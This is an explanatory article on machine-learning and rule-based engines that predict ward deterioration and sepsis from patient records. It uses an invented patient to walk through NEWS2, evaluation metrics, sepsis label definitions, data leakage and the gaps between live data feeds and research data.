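# Machine-learning engines that predict illness from patient histories: design, data and failures

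## What a patient context history is and what a learned engine does with it

A patient context history is the time-ordered record of what staff and devices measured, observed and did for one person. It holds pulse and blood pressure, blood tests, diagnoses, nurses' notes, drugs ordered and given, and the circumstances around each. Hospitals keep most of it in the electronic health record. At home, the data may come from a watch or a motion sensor.

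A reasoning engine is the part of a monitoring system that turns this history into a conclusion. Here the conclusion is a risk, such as the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die, suffer a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next day. Clinicians call such a sudden worsening "deterioration". An engine can raise alarms for patients who are fine or miss patients who are about to collapse. Both errors tend to become more common when the patients in its training data differ from those on the ward.

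Engineers build these engines either by writing the reasoning down as rules or by having an algorithm learn it from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known.

### From context to context history

The term "context" comes from computer science. In the early 1990s researchers began to write software that adapted to the user's surroundings, and they used the term for what the software had to take into account. Most early definitions listed examples, such as location, nearby people and time of day. In 1999 Dey and Abowd, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, objected that such a list doesn't help to classify anything missing from it. They defined context as "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of an entity", where an entity is a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and a program. In their example,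 someone is adding up weights in a spreadsheet. The user's country is context because it determines whether the weights are in pounds or kilograms, but the presence of other people in the room is not, because it doesn't affect the task.

Dey and Abowd ranked location, identity, time and activity above all other kinds of context. Each leads to further facts, just as a hospital number leads to a patient's allergies and past operations. Activity matters especially in medicine. In *Context-Aware Medical Systems within Healthcare Environments*, Zon, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) give the example of a heart rate of 160, which may be harmless in someone exercising but a dangerous arrhythmia in someone asleep. Their review found only 25 context-aware systems that patients or staff had used outside a laboratory, 14 of them in tests on fewer than 25 people.

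A patient context history records earlier situations as well as the current one. A pulse of 104 is a rise if the morning reading was 84 and a fall if it was 120, so a system must keep the earlier reading to tell which has happened. In May 2005 a workshop in Munich was devoted to storing past contexts. The *Proceedings of ECHISE'05* (2005) deal mostly with offices, smart homes and city streets, but include one case study from personal healthcare. In the opening paper, Stephen Voida and Elizabeth Mynatt argued that systems that keep context over time can follow trends and detect patterns. They also warned that the risk of exposing private details grows as more context is stored.

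Barbosa's *Multi-Temporal Aspects on Contextual Variability Modeling* later divided the field into past, present and future. The past is the context history, a chronological sequence of stored contexts. The present is a profile, a running summary inferred from that history. The future is context prediction, which can draw on the person's own history or on the histories of similar people. How often to store a context depends on the use. A patient in intensive care needs more frequent recording than a container on a cargo ship. The paper left open whether the interval could adapt, so that recording becomes more frequent once a patient is critical. Hospital wards already adjust the interval this way, as the example below shows.

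### The parts of a monitoring system

A monitoring system has to collect readings, store them, interpret them and alert someone when needed. *Context-aware real-time assistant architecture for pervasive healthcare* (Yuan, 2014) describes CARA, a system designed for older people living at home. A wearable sensor, a smartphone and sensors around the house supply readings, which a server stores. The reasoning engine labels the situation as normal or as one of three grades of concern, and the system notifies a remote caregiver, who can open a video link. On a hospital ward, nurses take most of the readings with equipment such as blood-pressure cuffs, the electronic health record stores them, and the alert may be a message to the nurse in charge.

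Mrs Lind, an invented ward patient, is 71 and had bowel surgery two days ago. These are her vital signs over 12 hours, with the hospital score explained in the next part.

| Time | Breaths/min | Oxygen saturation | Extra oxygen | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Pulse | Temp. (°C) | Mental state | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 16 | 97% | none | 128 | 84 | 37.2 | alert | 0 |
| 12:00 | 18 | 96% | none | 122 | 94 | 37.9 | alert | 1 |
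| 16:00 | 20 | 95% | none | 112 | 104 | 38.3 | alert | 3 |
| 18:00 | 22 | 94% | none | 108 | 108 | 38.4 | alert | 6 |
| 19:00 | 24 | 95% | 2 L/min | 102 | 112 | 38.6 | alert | 9 |
| 20:00 | 26 | 94% | 6 L/min | 96 | 118 | 38.7 | newly confused | 14 |

Her record also holds entries of other kinds.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Blood sample. Results at 10:10: white cells 13.8 × 10⁹/L, creatinine 88 µmol/L |
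| 11:15 | Nursing note: left her breakfast, "doesn't feel right" |
| 14:30 | Nursing note: abdomen more sore, very little urine since morning |
| 16:30 | Blood sample. Results at 17:40: white cells 17.2 × 10⁹/L, creatinine 121 µmol/L, lactate 2.9 mmol/L |
| 18:20 | Doctor orders an intravenous antibiotic; first dose at 19:05 |

White cell counts rise with infection, creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, and lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen. At 23:00 staff moved Mrs Lind to intensive care with sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection.

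### Reasoning written by hand

The last column of the first table shows NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score and the standard score for adults in English hospitals. A nurse gives each measurement points for its distance from normal, then adds up the points. The cut-offs come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
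|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths/min | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Extra oxygen | | yes | | no | | | |
| Systolic pressure | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Mental state | | | | alert | | | confused or less responsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 35 or less | | above 35, up to 36 | above 36, up to 38 | above 38, up to 39 | above 39 | |

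(A separate saturation scale is for patients who need a lower oxygen target because of lung disease.) A patient with a total of 5 or 6 needs an urgent review, and one with 7 or more needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) recommends readings at least every 12 hours at a score of 0, every four to six hours at 1 to 4, and hourly from 5. Mrs Lind scored 3 at 16:00, so her next readings could have waited until 20:00 or later, but her nurse came back at 18:00 because of the lactate result.

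The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) says the score was developed from an analysis of patient data, the ranges already used in other scores, and group discussion, though later papers often describe it as expert opinion. Before the 2012 launch, the developers compared the score with 33 others on 198,755 sets of vital signs from one hospital. It did best at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or go unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours. The first version treated a single measurement worth 3 points as equal to a total of 5. The College downgraded that trigger after an analysis found that escalating care on that basis would add 40% to the workload and catch only 3% more adverse outcomes.

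The College left out age because its relation to the body's response is complex, urine output because wards do not measure it for most patients, and other illnesses because the vital signs ought to reflect them. These choices are sensible for a score that any nurse must be able to work out on paper, but they had drawbacks in Mrs Lind's case. By 16:00 all five of her numerical vital signs had been worsening for eight hours, and her score was 3. It would have been 6 if her breathing rate had been one breath a minute higher and her systolic pressure 2 mmHg lower. The score did not include her low urine output or her rising white cell count. Later, when her oxygen went from 2 to 6 litres a minute, she still got 2 points for it. The Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* acknowledges this weakness for patients with COVID-19.

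Fixed cut-offs also rely on "normal" ranges, which Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025) list among the score's limitations in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*. Someone whose healthy systolic pressure is 98 gets 2 points at every reading. Correcting this requires that person's history, which the formula does not use.

CARA's hand-written rules take more context into account. One raises an alert if heart rate or breathing rate is very high and the person is not exercising, which resolves the case of the heart rate of 160. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a reading can belong partly to two categories. For example, a room at 18 °C is to some degree "low" and to some degree "medium". This makes the jumps between categories less abrupt than in a points table. But as the number of rules grows, they can conflict. Yuan gives the example of one rule that turns the lights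 on at night if the person is not asleep and another that turns them off if the person is watching television. CARA needed a separate program to catch such conflicts whenever someone added a rule.

CARA also stores solved cases. For a new situation, the engine retrieves the most similar cases and takes a vote weighted by similarity, so four fairly close cases labelled "warning" can outvote a single closer one labelled "normal". If the vote is too weak, the engine uses the fuzzy rules instead. It records which cases and rules produced each conclusion, so a caregiver can check how the conclusion was reached.

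### Reasoning learned from records

A learned engine occupies the same place in the system, but its numbers come from past patients' data. The developers take a large set of old admissions. At chosen moments in each admission, they keep only the history visible by then and label it by whether the event followed within the set period. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted risks fit the labels as closely as it can make them. The same calculation then gives a probability for a new patient. The history can enter the model as summary columns (latest pulse, change in pulse since morning) or as a sequence of event tokens, with one coded entry per event.

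An early example stands halfway between the two approaches. The thesis *ChronicPrediction* proposed a model for people with long-term illnesses, fed with their own reports of diet and exercise and with their measurements. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each risk factor is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Every node carries a table of probabilities given its direct causes, its "parents", and the probability of a whole situation is the product of the entries:

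P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In an invented network of three nodes, inactivity affects blood pressure, and blood pressure affects heart disease. Half of inactive people have high blood pressure, compared with 30% of active people. Heart disease develops in 10% of people with high blood pressure and 4% of the rest. An inactive person's risk is therefore 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%, and an active person's is 5.8%. Once a person is known to have high blood pressure, their risk is 10% whether or not they are active, because inactivity affects heart disease only through blood pressure in this network.

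In ChronicPrediction, experts could draw the arrows in the network, or software could derive them from historical data. Pittoli, Vianna and colleagues (2018), in *An intelligent system for prognosis of noncommunicable diseases' risk factors*, built such a network for coronary artery disease and used patient data to improve its predictions. The thesis tested its prototype on scenarios that paired an everyday situation with an expected effect. Such tests can show that the predicted risk moves in the right direction when someone stops exercising, but not that seven in a hundred people given a 7% risk develop the disease.

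*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) describes a current ward engine fitted to 901,491 admissions at seven US hospitals. The engine combines many small decision trees to predict whether a patient will die or move to intensive care in the next 24 hours, using demographics, vital signs, laboratory values and items that staff document.

At 16:00 an engine of this type could use Mrs Lind's age, her first blood results and the decline in her vital signs over eight hours, as well as the values that gave her 3 points. It might not have raised its estimate of her risk much. Plenty of patients have a fever and a fast pulse two days after surgery and go home well, and the estimate depends on how many such patients are in the training records and what happened to them. After 18:20 the antibiotic order would probably raise the estimate too. A doctor already suspected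 infection by then, so part of the prediction would reflect the doctor's own judgement.

### Measuring how well an engine does

Suppose an engine gives one risk to each of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom deteriorate. All the basic measures can be calculated from one invented table.

| Risk group | Average predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 | 1% |
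| Medium | 8% | 150 | 12 | 138 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

If the hospital alerts only on the high group, it flags 50 patients.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events that the engine flags: 20 of 40, or 50%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves alone: 930 of 960, or 97%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that the event follows: 20 of 50, or 40%.

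Lowering the same engine's threshold so that it also alerts on the medium group raises sensitivity to 80%. Specificity falls to 82.5% and positive predictive value to 16%, and false alarms rise from 30 to 168.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a random patient who did not, with ties counting half. It does not depend on any one threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table holds 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not. In 28,104 of them the patient who deteriorated is in the higher group, and 8,592 are ties, so the AUROC is (28,104 + 4,296) / 38,400 = 0.84.

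Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Here it is good in the low and medium groups but poor in the high group, where the engine predicted 30 events and 20 occurred. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the predictions rank patients, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged.

Yuan's results for CARA depend heavily on the choice of measure and threshold. The test used 262 cases, with vital signs from a wearable sensor and the home simulated by a phone application. CARA flagged 54 of 70 abnormal cases and 5 of 192 normal ones, a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 97% and a positive predictive value of 92%. Using stored cases alone, without the fuzzy rules, found only 32 abnormal cases at the same confidence threshold. At the best threshold for stored cases alone, Yuan's percentages work out at 52 abnormal cases found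 and 12 false alarms, so the rules mainly reduced false alarms. Yuan also cautioned against using plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, because an engine that always answers "normal" would score 73% on these cases. Positive predictive value drops as events become rarer, and more than a quarter of the test cases were abnormal, far more than an ordinary week at home would produce.

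*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 ward patient encounters. The learned eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC, 0.895, followed by the hand-designed National Early Warning Score at 0.831. The paper lists AgileMD, which markets eCART, among its authors' affiliations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that eCARTv5 incorrectly ranks about 105 of every 1,000 pairs of one case and one non-case, and the National Early Warning Score about 169.

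## Deciding what to predict and how to label it

Developers have to settle six things before they train an engine: which patients it covers, when it makes its first prediction, how often it updates, how far ahead it looks, what event it predicts, and what staff will do about a high risk. It helps to start with the action, because the action limits the other choices. *Deep Learning Model to Predict Serious Infection Among Children* (2021) describes an engine designed to give staff time to prevent infections, for example by removing a risky central venous line, a tube that runs into a large vein. The engine predicts infections within the next 48 hours to leave time for this, and updates every eight hours to match shift changes and ward rounds. The table compares these choices with those for an invented sepsis engine on Mrs Lind's ward.

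| Choice | Line infections in children | Sepsis on Mrs Lind's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children in hospital with a central line | Adults not yet on treatment for an infection |
| First prediction | Admission or line insertion, whichever is earlier | Arrival on the ward |
| Updates | Every 8 hours | At each full set of vital signs |
| Horizon | 48 hours | 12 hours |
| Outcome | Positive blood culture, then at least four days of a new antibiotic | Sepsis-3 |
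| Action | Remove the line or intervene in another way | A doctor examines the patient within an hour |

The rule for choosing patients can use only facts that staff know when the engine makes its first prediction. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, give the example of an engine for heart patients. If developers pick those patients by their discharge codes, the hospital can't tell at admission which patients the engine is for. Leaving out patients who later died causes the same problem.

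A longer horizon gives staff more time but makes prediction harder. Most of the studies in the review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (2021) used horizons between 30 minutes and 72 hours. The review cites a fall in AUROC from 0.88 at the time of the event to 0.74 four hours before it. Updating predictions more often also creates more chances for false alarms.

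In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) measured how much these choices matter. Using 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital, they framed sepsis prediction in four ways and tested five algorithms on each. In one version, the engine made its prediction exactly 12 hours before onset for each sepsis patient and at a random moment for every other patient. In another, it predicted every six hours whether sepsis would begin within the next 12. The best AUROC was 0.906 in the fixed-time version and 0.756 in the six-hourly one, where the algorithm that had scored 0.906 scored only 0.566.

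The fixed-time version scored better, but it is useless on a ward because nobody knows when a patient is exactly 12 hours from sepsis. Its model had also learned to associate high oxygen saturation with sepsis, which is medically wrong. The six-hourly version is closer to real use, and only about one in 750 of its predictions came before a true onset, compared with about one in 16 in the fixed-time version.

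### Four labels for sepsis

No single entry in the record proves that a patient had sepsis, so developers have to work out the label from other entries. They have four common ways to do it.

- **Billing codes.** Coders assign diagnoses for payment, usually after discharge. Albu and colleagues warn that these codes carry no time of onset and that hospitals both undercode and overcode.
- **Sepsis-3.** The patient needs a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from a blood culture and an antibiotic given close together.
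- **SEP-1.** This is the US Medicare programme's quality-reporting measure. In the version that researchers compute from records, it requires two signs of general inflammation, such as a fast pulse and a high white cell count, together with organ dysfunction.
- **Adult Sepsis Event (ASE).** The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed this one for surveillance. It requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

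Suppose that a nurse took blood cultures from Mrs Lind at 18:30. The same record then gives several onset times.

| Label | Onset | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | none | Coders add it after discharge |
| SEP-1 | 16:30 | Blood sample with raised lactate; pulse and white cells already high |
| ASE | 16:30 | The same sample, provided that her antibiotics continue for several days |
| Sepsis-3, dated from suspicion | 18:30 | Blood cultures, with an antibiotic soon after |
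| Sepsis-3, dated from organ failure | 20:00 | New confusion adds a second SOFA point to the one for creatinine |

An alert at 17:00 would be half an hour late by SEP-1 and three hours early by the last row.

The two Sepsis-3 rows differ because the definition does not fix a time of onset. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three readings found in the literature: the time of organ failure, the time of suspected infection, and the earlier of the two. In one public database of intensive-care patients, the number of cases ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the reading. They trained three kinds of model on each reading. The AUROC varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between models and by up to 0.06 between readings. The weakest model under the "suspicion" reading (0.844) beat the strongest model under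 either of the others (0.832 and 0.829). Part of this gap arose because the study left out anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care, which excluded different patients under each reading. When the strictest exclusions were applied to all three readings, the best model's advantage under "suspicion" over "organ failure" shrank from 0.037 to 0.019.

The SOFA score has also changed. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* (2026), the same group of patients had 319 sepsis cases by the older inflammation criteria, 269 by SOFA and 249 by the revised SOFA-2. A hospital that updates its definition of sepsis therefore changes its labels, even if its patients stay the same.

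The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, shows a risk of using billing codes as labels. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, reports that Epic identified cases from billing data and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan's researchers found 0.63 with a definition closer to the official ones, but they also tested the model at a different hospital, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

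### One engine under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, kept the engine and patients the same and changed only the label. They tested the second version of Epic's model, which each health system trains on its own records. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on Sepsis-3 labels from about 250,000 encounters in early 2023. From March to August 2024, the engine scored adults at nine hospitals every 15 minutes, without showing staff the results. The main analysis used each patient's highest score before onset or discharge.

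| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among 198,494 encounters | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives a value equal to the share of positive cases in the data, so rare events produce low values.

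The engine ranked patients best under SEP-1, although the paper's summary says that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, the label the engine was trained on. The summary is right about positive predictive value, where Sepsis-3 has an advantage because it counts more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. The AUPRC is about 13 times what guessing would achieve for SEP-1, eight times for Sepsis-3 and six times for ASE.

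The choice of patients mattered even more than the label. In 68% of the encounters, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted. Very few of these people had sepsis, and the engine could easily rank most of them low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Any of these onset times may differ from the time when treatment should start. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would begin antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An engine that correctly predicted Sepsis-3 six hours ahead would therefore prompt treatment an hour later than these clinicians wanted, on average. Because all eight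 patients had sepsis, the survey can't show how many patients without it the same clinicians would have treated unnecessarily.

### Deterioration and the events that treatment prevents

Labels for general deterioration usually combine several events. eCARTv5, for instance, counts transfers to intensive care as well as deaths. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) counts only death or cardiac arrest, at any point in the stay. If Mrs Lind recovers in intensive care without an arrest, she is a case under eCARTv5's label but not under the other.

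Including transfers gives developers many more events to learn from, but a transfer is a decision by staff. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* (2026) criticises an earlier model for counting every transfer, because the label then also reflected clinicians' judgement, staffing and how full the unit was. If intensive care had had no bed at 23:00 and Mrs Lind had recovered on the ward, her record would show no event. Unequal access to care can distort the label in the same way.

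Successful treatment also means that some patients who would have become seriously ill are recorded as non-cases. Suppose that 100 patients have the same combination of falling blood pressure and rising lactate, and that 40 of them would need intensive care if nobody treated them. Staff treat 60 patients early, which halves their risk from 40% to 20%. Twelve of those 60 go to intensive care, along with 16 of the other 40, so the records show 28 events and the engine learns a risk of 28%. That is a good forecast if the ward goes on treating patients as before, but it is far too low for a patient whom staff leave untreated because the score looked reassuring, since that patient's risk is 40%.

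*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to state that such predictions hold under the care patients received, and to use a study designed to test cause and effect if they want to know what treatment does. Developers can also build treatment into the outcome. *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)* (2025) reasons that blood pressure means less once a child is on drugs that support the circulation, and replaces it with a score that also rises with the need for those drugs. After launch, the engine's own alerts add to the problem by prompting treatment.

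### Information from after the prediction

Data leakage means training or testing an engine with information that it would not have at the moment of prediction. Mrs Lind's second creatinine value came from a sample taken at 16:30, but the laboratory did not report it until 17:40. If developers file the value under 16:30, the engine's 17:00 prediction will use a result that nobody could see for another 40 minutes. Albu and colleagues recommend using the reporting time for the inputs and the sample time for the label, because the sample time reflects the state of the patient's body.

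Diagnosis codes cause a much larger leak. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital from an admission's codes alone, with no vital signs or blood tests, and the AUROCs were 0.97 to 0.98. Codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. A patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain may end the stay with codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest, so a model given those codes can easily predict the death using information that wasn't available at admission.

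Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 published prediction studies that used the same family of public databases. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the current admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against it. A flag that marks a condition as present on admission does not solve the problem, because coders add both the codes and the flag after the stay. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using a piece of data only from the time the record system stored it.

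Developers can also leak the label through their choice of where each patient's history ends. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes training sets in which sepsis patients' histories stop at onset while everyone else's run to discharge. A model can then separate the groups by time since admission, without learning anything about sepsis.

### When the input is a clinician's suspicion

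An input can be available early enough to use and still reflect only what the staff already suspect. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for the 60 patients they are worried about, 28 of whom have or develop sepsis. An engine that flags every patient with a lactate order, without using the result, has a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 97% and an AUROC of 0.83. But it finds none of the 12 patients the doctors missed, and it gives every patient the same score until the doctors order the tests.

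Real engines can pick up the same signal. The developers of eCARTv5 noted that staff tend to order lactate only for patients who are actively deteriorating, so they counted a lactate result for no more than 24 hours. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity. These models performed almost as well as published ones that used the full record.

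Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first Epic model for this dependence. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis by either the SEP-1 or the surveillance criteria. For each patient they looked for the first sign of a treatment plan, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, this sign came before the patient met the criteria. They then took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time.

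| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the engine did no better than chance. Its reliance on clinicians' actions explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data to predict from. The median number of laboratory and drug orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that a good part of the Epic model's drop came from the harder task, and the rest from its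 reliance on what clinicians had done.

The method may also exaggerate the drop. Patients with sepsis often had only a few hours of scores before the first order, while patients who never had such an order were scored until discharge, which gave them more chances of a high score. Yang and colleagues note more generally that cutting off the data changes which patients and predictions remain, so the difference can't measure how much clinicians' judgement contributed.

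The result also comes from only one engine. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that the second Epic model kept an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians recognized sepsis.

### Testing whether the engine is ahead of the staff

Nobody can observe the moment when a clinician first becomes worried. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that developers name a recorded event in advance as a "recognition proxy" for that moment. The proxy might be a note of concern, a test order or the start of treatment. If developers claim only that the engine predicts a future event before staff recognise the problem, they should test it on predictions made before the proxy and repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies.

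A stronger claim is that the engine detects an ongoing change earlier than the staff do. Yang and colleagues set three tests for this claim.

1. **Is there an independent standard?** Reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened later, and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery. The set has to include patients who had no later event. Validated rules can replace the reviewers.
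2. **Does the engine agree with that standard?** Its probabilities should separate patients who have departed from the expected course from those who have not, and should be well calibrated. The developers also count false alerts per unit of patient time.
3. **Does the alert come before the proxy?** The developers compare the time of the first alert with both the reviewers' judgements and the proxy.

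Suppose that reviewers see nothing unusual in Mrs Lind's record at 12:00 but do at 16:00. An alert at 11:00 would forecast a change that was not yet visible. An alert at 14:00 would be impossible to classify, because the change became visible at some unknown time between 12:00 and 16:00. An alert at 17:00 would come an hour after the reviewers' "yes". It would be 80 minutes before the antibiotic order, but half an hour after the blood sample for lactate and nearly six hours after a nurse wrote that Mrs Lind "doesn't feel right". Whether the engine alerted before the staff recognised the change depends on which of these entries counts as recognition.

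Yang and colleagues' proposal is an argument about method. They analysed no patient data and leave the cost and reliability of the reviews to be checked for each task. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024) used a cheaper check, dividing sepsis patients by whether staff had ordered a sepsis screen or a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage. The engine's results among patients without such an order show whether it can find cases that staff have not yet suspected.

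Sometimes staff already suspect the illness and need to know whom to treat first. The engine can then legitimately use a lactate order or a nurse's worry as evidence. Yang and colleagues accept this use, provided that developers test the engine at that stage of care and hospitals use it only at that stage. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) gives an example with 34,087 patients. Two models sorted people with suspected sepsis by their likelihood of having it and of going into shock. About 40% fell into a "possible sepsis" group, where very few went on to develop sepsis and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to outcomes. Such an engine could help a doctor at 18:20 decide which of several patients needs antibiotics first. Good results at that task would not show that it could alert staff to Mrs Lind's illness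 at 14:30, when her nurse had recorded a sorer abdomen and very little urine but nobody had ordered a test.

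## Building the history from records and sensors

An engine could have used the nurse's 14:30 note about Mrs Lind only if its context history included nursing notes and the note arrived in time. The sources that feed this history record data at very different rates.

| Source | Typical rate | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' vital signs | Every 1 to 12 hours, more often if the patient seems ill | Nights, busy shifts, late charting |
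| Laboratory tests | About daily in hospital, months apart outside it | No value unless somebody orders the test |
| Diagnoses, drugs and notes | Whenever staff write them | Care at other hospitals |
| Bedside monitor | Heart tracing hundreds of times a second, summary values every second to every minute | Loose leads, trips to the scanner, wards without monitors |
| Watch or wristband | Pulse every few seconds or minutes, steps by the minute, sleep by the night | Charging, bathing, weeks in a drawer |
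| Questionnaires | Weekly to yearly | People stop answering |

Many patients have almost no recorded history. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 2,027,582 patients at a Toronto children's hospital, and the median record spanned one day. A whole source can also be missing. For a long time, the research cohort UK Biobank lacked general-practice records for many of its participants.

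### Three times for every value

A laboratory value has separate times for when someone took the blood, when the analyser produced the number and when staff could see it. Yang and colleagues ask developers to keep these times separate for every important input. Here are some of Mrs Lind's entries, with invented filing times.

| Entry | Taken | Produced | Visible | In the 17:00 history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
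| First creatinine, 88 µmol/L | 09:00 | 09:55 | 10:10 | yes |
| Vital signs | 16:00 | 16:00 | 16:12 | yes |
| Order for a lactate test | n/a | 16:20 | 16:20 | yes |
| Second creatinine, 121 µmol/L | 16:30 | 17:25 | 17:40 | no |
| Lactate, 2.9 mmol/L | 16:30 | 17:25 | 17:40 | no |

To rebuild the history as it stood at 17:00, a developer keeps every entry that was visible by then. If an entry has several versions, the developer keeps the newest one visible at 17:00. The developer counts each value's age from the time it was taken, so the creatinine of 88 is eight hours old even though it reached the record less than seven hours ago.

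Earlier versions of a record matter because hospitals overwrite their data. Suppose the nurse had typed Mrs Lind's 16:00 temperature as 36.3 and corrected it to 38.3 at 17:15. A research database would probably hold only the corrected value, while an engine running at 17:00 would have received a normal temperature.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much such differences reduced an engine's performance at the University of Michigan. The engine estimated each inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They ran it on live data for a year without showing staff the scores. Later they extracted the same patients' data from the research warehouse and ran the model again.

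The AUROC was 0.767 on the live feed and 0.783 on the warehouse data. In the previous year's warehouse data it had been 0.778. The drop from that earlier test to live use therefore splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

The first part comes from changes in patients and practice between the two years, which made the task slightly easier. The second comes from the data feed alone. Both are small enough to be chance, but the team also found specific faults that other hospitals are likely to share:

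- Flags marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result.
- Start and end dates of drugs changed as doctors revised the treatment.
- Doctors often cancelled or changed drug orders, so the team switched to recording the doses that nurses gave. These entries come later but are more stable.
- The live feed failed on 10 of 356 days. Most of the patients whose live and warehouse scores differed widely had been in hospital during a failure.

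The fault that reduced performance most was in the data on drugs from the previous 90 days, which should already have been final. The warehouse was between a day and a week behind, so the live system had to get the most recent records from another source. When the team replaced the live version of these columns with the warehouse version, the AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study.

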